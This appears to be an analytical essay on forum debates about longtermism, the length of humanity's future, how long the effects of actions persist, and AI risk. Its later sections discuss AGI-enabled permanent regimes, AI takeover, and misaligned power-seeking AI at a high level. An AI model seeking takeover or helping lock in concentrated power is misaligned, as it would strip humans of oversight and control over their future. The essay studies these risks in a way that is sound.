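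A similar dispute took place in the comments on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. One reader found it absurd that even a constant risk of 0.01% per century leaves humanity with practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. Thorstad answered that, in most models, humanity has a chance of never going extinct only if the risk keeps falling forever, exponentially or faster. Mathematically, a slower decline is enough. If the risk starts at 20% this century and each later century's risk is 20% divided by the square of that century's number, giving 5% in the second and 2.2% in the third, humanity has a 70% chance of lasting forever. But Thorstad is right to ask what would keep reducing the risk.

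Space settlement might make extinction less likely over time, because colonies could keep founding new ones and a disaster in one place need not reach the others. The forum commenter David Mathers suggests that the risk of losing them all might be under 1 in 100,000 per century once there are about 60 expanding colonies. Thorstad replies that colonies mainly protect against natural disasters, and Ord puts the risk from these at only one in ten thousand over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few settlers on Mars would stop an AI capable of taking over the Earth.

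Rendall answers in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that some settlers would cut off contact because they feared this scenario, and that only a minority of settlements would have to survive. A reader objected that a hostile AI could send probes, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Settlements around other stars would be safer, but they are probably many centuries away at best, and at a 20% risk per century humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting 2,000 years. Space settlement could help keep the risk low, but it will probably come too late to end the time of perils.

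Melchin recommended a forum discussion that contains a more general case for optimism. In *AGB's Quick takes*, AGB (2020) had asked for the best arguments that extinction risk will eventually become extremely low, noting that humanity can expect another billion years only if the annual risk falls below about one in a billion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the two main questions were whether a very stable civilisation is possible and whether people will try to build one. He thought both were fairly likely, and gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting a billion years even if it never left the Earth.

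Christiano compared the problem to building a computer that performs trillions of operations without an error that ruins the result. Parts fail, and a bigger machine has more parts. Someone in the early twentieth century might have thought such reliability hopeless, but there were many possible designs, and people kept looking for one that worked. The comparison is a good reason not to rule out stability on general grounds. It is a weaker reason to expect success, because engineers can learn from a failed computer and try again, which humanity could not do after extinction.

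AGB was more cynical about whether people would be willing to try, and keep trying, for so long. Melchin reacted similarly, quoting Christiano's two questions and wondering how much the belief in existential security depends on being more optimistic about humanity than she is. So her low opinion of people's moral record affects how long she expects the future to be, as well as how good. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt thought stable political systems were possible but warned that they "might however be utterly horrific to us". Melchin's remark about totalitarianism may therefore have deserved more weight than she finally gave it.

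### The Lindy rule

Under the Lindy rule, the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. In a common version, anything has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. AGB applied this to civilisation, which is about 10,000 years old, and got a roughly 1 in 100,000 chance that it reaches a billion years. Cotton-Barratt preferred to start from self-propagating systems that process information, of which life, at roughly four billion years old, is the oldest example. By the same rule, life has an 80% chance of lasting another billion years.

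Melchin sees no reason to use self-propagating systems as the baseline. She wants to apply the rule only to "a morally worthwhile human civilisation", which hasn't existed for long. She has a good point, since the survival of bacteria or ants would be little comfort to someone who cares about people. Max Daniel, another participant in the discussion, also raised the possibility of survivorship bias, since other kinds of self-propagating system may have appeared and died out without a trace. He guessed that this was probably not a serious problem.

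But her choice of baseline doesn't make the expected future short. Under the rule, a 10,000-year-old civilisation has a small chance of lasting an enormously long time, which pulls up the average. Even if we ignore everything after the next billion years, the average is about 115,000 more years, or 1,150 centuries, which is longer than a constant risk of 0.1% per century would give. If morally worthwhile civilisation is only 200 years old, the same calculation still gives about 3,000 years. To show that the expected future is short, Melchin has to argue that the record of survival is a poor guide because technology has raised the risk. AGB makes this argument, which is a better reason for doubt than Melchin's complaint about the baseline.

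### Rough estimates and Pascal's mugging

All of these figures come from multiplying guesses. Melchin doesn't reject such calculations in principle, but she is reluctant to rely on them when the probability is small and uncertain. She writes that her own record with them is very poor because the value she predicted "does not materialise". She prefers cluster thinking, which weighs several lines of argument without letting a huge number in one of them decide the conclusion.

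Her experience is to be expected if people choose the option with the highest estimate, since that estimate often has the largest error in its favour. A commenter replied that a more careful calculation would correct for this and could still favour the far future. Whether it does depends on the size of the original advantage. In Greaves and colleagues' example, the AI donation did 2,500 times as much good as health programmes. If the risk is certain to fall from 20% to 0.1% after this century, the donation does 250 times as much. If there is only a 10% chance of that fall, it does about 25 times as much. The guess that £1 billion buys a 0.001% reduction could easily be wrong by a factor of 25, so Melchin's distrust of rough estimates is much more damaging when combined with her doubts about the future's length.

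Mathers is less pessimistic than Thorstad about future risk but sympathises with his view that if people keep finding ways these estimates could be wildly wrong, they should at some point stop trusting them.

Melchin also mentions Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. You almost certainly won't get the reward, but if it is large enough, handing over your wallet still has the higher expected value. She worries that longtermists similarly give priority to a small probability of a very large civilisation.

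Commenters argued in several replies that the probability of a very long future is too high for the comparison with Pascal's mugging. One pointed out that humanity lasting as long as a typical mammal species is far more plausible than the claims of "a magical mugger from the seventh dimension". Daniel, in AGB's thread, thought it reasonable to give long futures extra attention because so much is at stake in them, but only if there are independent reasons to think their probability isn't vanishingly small. Rendall's 5% or 10% would clearly pass this test, and even a 1% chance is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

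These replies answer the worry as Melchin states it, but the chance that a particular donation prevents a catastrophe is still tiny. At the rate in Greaves and colleagues' example, £10,000 changes the odds of catastrophe by one in ten billion. Scott Alexander, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, which Melchin later recommended, doubts that anyone can reliably calculate a reduction as small as 0.0001%, and thinks $30 million could probably buy a much larger one. By his arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, counting only people already alive.

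## How far ahead actions can reach, and what that means for AI risk

A long future matters to today's choices only if people can affect it. In *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, Melchin writes that she is unconvinced people can reliably have a positive impact lasting more than 100 years, "maybe within a factor of 3" (roughly 33 to 300 years). She makes an exception for lock-ins, which are states humanity can never escape, such as extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. If people can prevent or shape one within that time, their influence could last indefinitely.

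Melchin cares only about lock-ins that would be as bad as today's world or worse, or perhaps not much better. She therefore has little interest in longtermist projects such as improving how institutions make decisions, unless they help prevent such a lock-in.

Extinction is an awkward example for Melchin because its permanence adds little to her reasons for preventing it. She isn't very concerned about the lost potential, and an empty world contains no misery. She does care "very much" about the short-term impact, presumably the deaths of everyone alive, but those deaths would be just as bad if intelligent life returned a thousand years later. Permanence adds much more to her reasons for preventing a tyranny or a world of lasting misery.

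One commenter concluded that s-risks are the only existential risks Melchin is likely to care about. The commenter asked why this didn't lead her to AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), since a misaligned AI could lock in vast suffering this century. Posting as D_M_x, Melchin later thanked the writer of an introduction to s-risks, saying she had wanted to learn about their practical implications for a while but never knew where to start.

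### How effects wash out

An effect "washes out" when the world ends up much as it would have been anyway. A later government may repeal a good law, or another campaign might have won the same law ten years later. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, offers a simple model of this. He calls anything that ends the difference a nullifying event, and assumes that such events arrive at a constant yearly rate *r*. If an action raises the chance of a better state by *p*, and that state is better by *v* each year, the action's expected value is roughly

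p × v / r

If effects end at a rate of 1% a year, they last 100 years on average, which is Melchin's central figure, and 99% of their value arrives within about 461 years.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on health programmes, which he assumes provide 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk. He makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if all of humanity worked on nothing but reducing existential risk for a thousand years, the risk would fall by only one percentage point. On that assumption, $1 million buys a reduction of 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity stays in the Solar System, spending on existential risk does more good than spending on health only if the yearly chance of a nullifying event is below about 1 in 80 million. If humanity spreads to other stars, the threshold is about 1 in 7,400, because a lasting effect reaches more and more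 people.

The threshold for a civilisation that stays in the Solar System rises to about 1 in 170 under more generous assumptions, namely that $1 million cuts the risk by one in ten billion and that future civilisation produces a hundred times as much value each year as today's. At a rate of 1 in 100, health programmes are still the better option under all three sets of assumptions. At 1 in 300, the far end of Melchin's range, they are the worse option under the third set, so her "factor of 3" can change the answer.

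Nobody knows the true rate, though, and a small chance of a very long effect can dominate the average. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an effect that lasts a million years is worth 1,000 expected years, ten times as much as an effect that is certain but fades at 1% a year. Melchin could ignore that chance only if she put it well below 1 in 10,000. Tarsney gets a similar result when he returns to his harsher assumptions. He assumes a 1-in-1,000 chance of space settlement and, if it happens, a 1-in-1,000 chance that the nullifying rate is at most one in a million per year. Spending on existential risk then does about 47 times as much good as the health programmes.

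Melchin could reply that she asked for *reliable* influence, and a 1-in-1,000 chance isn't reliable. Tarsney has some sympathy with this, because he worries that the longtermist's advantage may depend on assumptions with a combined probability of 10^-18 or less, and that acting on such odds may be fanatical.

She also asked for *positive* influence, which gives her a better reply. The million-year effect is worth 1,000 expected years only if it is certain to be good. Its net value falls to 100 expected years, no more than the effect that fades, if it has a 55% chance of being good and a 45% chance of being equally bad, and to zero if the odds are even.

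### Religions, constitutions and referendums

Melchin asked for examples of intentional impacts that lasted more than a few hundred years. One commenter cited Jewish and Christian institutions built to preserve a faith and keep peace among its members, along with Chinese dynasties and several European monarchies that planned for centuries. The commenter conceded that only a minority of such plans worked. Another mentioned the Quran, the Buddhist Pali canon, the US constitution and the works of Shakespeare.

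A reader called Khorton agreed that everyone affects the distant future but doubted that anyone can decide how. Khorton gave the example of the Bible, which has had a massive influence, not all of it good, and said the apostle Paul could not have predicted what his letters would lead to within two centuries.

This answers the examples of books better than the examples of institutions. A church that still teaches its founders' creed after a thousand years has done roughly what they wanted. But founders of rival faiths can't all have been right about what would be good for the world, and the list of examples leaves out the many plans that failed. Melchin doubts that people can reliably do good over such long periods, and the examples show only that people can deliberately make something last.

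Tarsney also thinks that lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle than lack of power. Someone who knew the likely consequences of every possible action could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a good path, and include enough correct scientific discoveries to persuade people to follow it. Real forecasters know far less. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell close to chance, but stayed above it, about five years out. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Melchin's limit has a precedent in the philosopher G. E. Moore, whom Tarsney quotes. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody acting rationally would rely on a forecast reaching beyond "a few centuries at most".

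One commenter thought people could guide the future without seeing so far ahead, and cited a talk in which Nick Bostrom uses a chess analogy. A player can tell that a position is improving without foreseeing the end of the game, and Bostrom suggests that people could similarly aim for more technology, collaboration and wisdom. Someone replied that this didn't sound very different from judging one's impact by progress against malaria and other painful diseases. If the best guide to a good future is whether things are improving now, much neartermist work would count as longtermist too.

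The best measurements of persistence concern laws. In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff, studied more than 800 policies that US states had put to close referendums since 1900. He compared those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, because luck partly decides such close votes. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that had passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had failed.

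Many of the failed policies passed within the first few decades, and then the gap closed much more slowly. If it shrank at a constant rate, a 40-point gap after 100 years would be 16 points after 200, but he expects it to be significantly larger. He estimates that passing a policy keeps it in place for at least 100 extra years on average, whereas effective altruist organisations typically assumed about five. He attributes this to people no longer paying attention to an issue after the vote.

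These results fit Melchin's limit well, and the slowing decline suggests that some effects last much longer than a constant rate would imply. But they measure whether a policy is in force, and a policy can stay in force long after it stops doing any good. One commenter noted that bad policies persist too. Freitas-Groff also warns that technology, such as transformative AI, may make a policy irrelevant.

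### How AI could make a regime permanent

Past regimes fell because rulers died, successors disagreed with them, soldiers rebelled, neighbours invaded or new technology changed who held power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these causes. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

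A regime with AGI could store its founding values in artificial minds and keep copies in many places, using error correction to stop them degrading. It could reload an original copy to settle disputes or check whether later systems' goals had drifted. AI soldiers and officials that shared the regime's goals would not want to rebel. If the regime also had more military and economic power than everyone else combined, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

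They claim that this is feasible, but say much less about how likely it is. They are least sure that AI systems would keep the same values while learning about a changing world. Removing only one source of change may also have little effect. They cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

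Their definition of lock-in is also broader than Melchin's. It covers any event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how an important feature of the long-run future will turn out. This would include the case of a ruler who could give up power but almost certainly never will.

William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that such a process could start before anyone has the technology to complete it. A government that can secure its power for ten years may use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He thinks even the American founders might turn out to have shaped the far future, if the United States builds AI-enforced institutions on their liberal ideas. Khorton's objection applies here too, because the founders could not have foreseen AI, just as Paul could not have foreseen the Crusades.

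In his forum summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, MacAskill estimates a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress, will begin within ten years.

If he is even roughly right, Melchin's exception covers a lot. A commenter had already told her that lock-ins such as extinction, permanent collapse and AI-enabled bad values "are the main things that longtermists are working on", and so couldn't see how her view criticized longtermism. The commenter is mostly right, because her 100-year limit counts against trying to improve institutions or values gradually over centuries, but not against trying to prevent a permanent dictatorship in the 2040s.

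Melchin and MacAskill would still disagree about whether a merely pleasant future is worth preventing.

### The shift from extinction to concentrated power

Longtermists have shifted their attention towards the lock-in risks that best fit Melchin's values. Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that many who used to focus on extinction now worry more about a small group using AI to seize extreme power.

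One reason she gives is that alignment looks more promising than some people expected, since AI systems can now take a brief, vague request and work out accurately what the person wants. Another is that AI progress by May 2026 had been continuous and "medium-fast", which may give ambitious people enough time to plan how to control superintelligence but not give governments enough time to adapt. US politics also looked worse to her than she might have expected at this stage. But she suspects that fashion played a part too, because concentrated power is easier to discuss with the public than extinction.

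Hutchinson shares much of Melchin's doubt. She has a strong intuition that the effects of actions fade, often within years, and had treated extinction as the clear exception. She now trusts that intuition less, because a world with superintelligence may be too unfamiliar for past experience to guide us. AI could let dictators live forever, but rapid technological change has also tended to disrupt existing powers.

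In a comment on her post, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He said the difficulty of predicting such an event's effects lowers the second figure, but not by enough to change his view. His first estimate is so low partly because he thinks an AI that took over would probably itself spread through space. He also thinks that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species would probably develop technology in the time the Earth has left.

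On this view, preventing an AI takeover is mainly about who runs the future, which makes it harder to treat extinction as a special case that requires no difficult predictions. People who want to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future have to judge that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that judgment while refusing to compare, for example, American and Chinese dominance. Melchin could accept the parallel and distrust both judgments.

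MacAskill also surveyed participants at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. The 16 people who answered ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth, though he warned that they were probably not representative. He estimated that AI safety still received perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on concentrated power, so longtermists' stated priorities may have changed more than their funding.

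The new priority partly fits Melchin's views, since a cruel regime that never ends is clearly a bad lock-in by her standards. But it requires people to predict which political outcomes will last and which will be worse, and she doubts they can.

### AI risk for the sake of people now alive

Someone can worry about AI without first settling how far ahead actions can reach. In April 2022 Melchin recommended two arguments for reducing existential risk that don't depend on longtermism. Carl Shulman made one, which she called the common-sense case, in an interview, and Scott Alexander made the other in his essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*.

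Alexander argues that misaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate, now several years old, of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. People who expect it that soon don't need to care about the year 30,000 to want it to be safe. He thinks longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree in practice, and he had to invent a case where they would. In that case, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty or remove a 1% chance of a war that kills all ten billion people, and poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, but a longtermist would much prefer to remove the risk of war.

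Whether AI safety is the best use of a donation on these terms depends on how much the donation reduces the risk. In the example from Greaves and colleagues, £10,000 cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in ten billion. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that saves 0.8 of a life in expectation, compared with roughly four if the same money went to the best health programmes. Alexander's more hopeful guess about what $30 million could achieve would put AI safety ahead.

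Rich countries routinely spend far more to save a life than health charities do, so government spending can meet a lower standard of cost-effectiveness. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* likewise suggests that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on the largest AI risks, and cites work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley. AI safety could therefore be well worth public money even if it isn't the best use of Melchin's own donations.

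MacAskill replied to Alexander that the agreement between the two camps is fragile. People who care only about those alive today might decide that AI's benefits to them, perhaps including immortality, are worth some risk, and want to speed up its development. They might also drop the cause if the danger came to seem more distant. From Melchin's point of view, dropping it would then be reasonable, since someone who works on AI because it may soon kill people should reconsider if it turns out that it won't.

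Her later comments on AI are mostly practical questions. After Leopold Aschenbrenner called for an effort on alignment as ambitious as the moon landing, Melchin objected that he had given no plan. She asked him to suppose he had convinced half the university-educated professionals in a city: "What, concretely, should we do now?" One commenter pointed to technical research on how to find out what AI models know, and suggested that people in finance could also use their influence.

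She also wrote a 15-point summary of Quintin Pope's objections to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so AI could turn out alien. Pope replies that AI systems learn mostly from human writing, which should make them more like people. They also disagree about what evolution implies for AI. Evolution selected for humans who had children, yet people now use contraception. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that AI training can also fail to instil the intended goal. Pope answers that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not select for valuing it, whereas AI systems learn about human values during training.

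Melchin, who described herself as "a non-ML person", was left wondering why Yudkowsky treats progress in current AI systems as a sign that the danger is near if he fears systems very unlike them. She does not say in either comment how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

### Neartermist giving, research or saving

Melchin prefers neartermist work if no bad lock-in can be avoided or shaped in the next few decades. She says her views are very similar to those of Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who had argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for improving health and wellbeing in clear and direct ways. Donors can often find out within a few years whether such work is succeeding.

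However, her 100-year limit doesn't lead directly to this. A century is much longer than the horizon of most health charities, and one commenter suggested she might be a "medium-termist" who puts climate change ahead of malaria nets. The referendum results strengthen this suggestion, because a good law that stays in force for an extra century could do far more than its supporters assumed.

Another commenter thought that uncertainty about the far future was a reason to learn more or to save. If a big asteroid were approaching and some smart people thought they could stop it, the right response to doubt would be to fund research, not to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. People could also invest their money or build up a movement so they would be ready when a lock-in approached.

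The case for research is convincing on Melchin's own terms, since she had named the likelihood of bad lock-ins as an important crux and planned to look into it. But the asteroid comparison assumes that everyone can see the danger coming, and she wasn't yet sure there was any. Saving is riskier, because the money has to stay with people who share the donor's aims, and they have to recognise the right moment to spend it. If MacAskill's estimate for AI is right, that moment could come within ten years.
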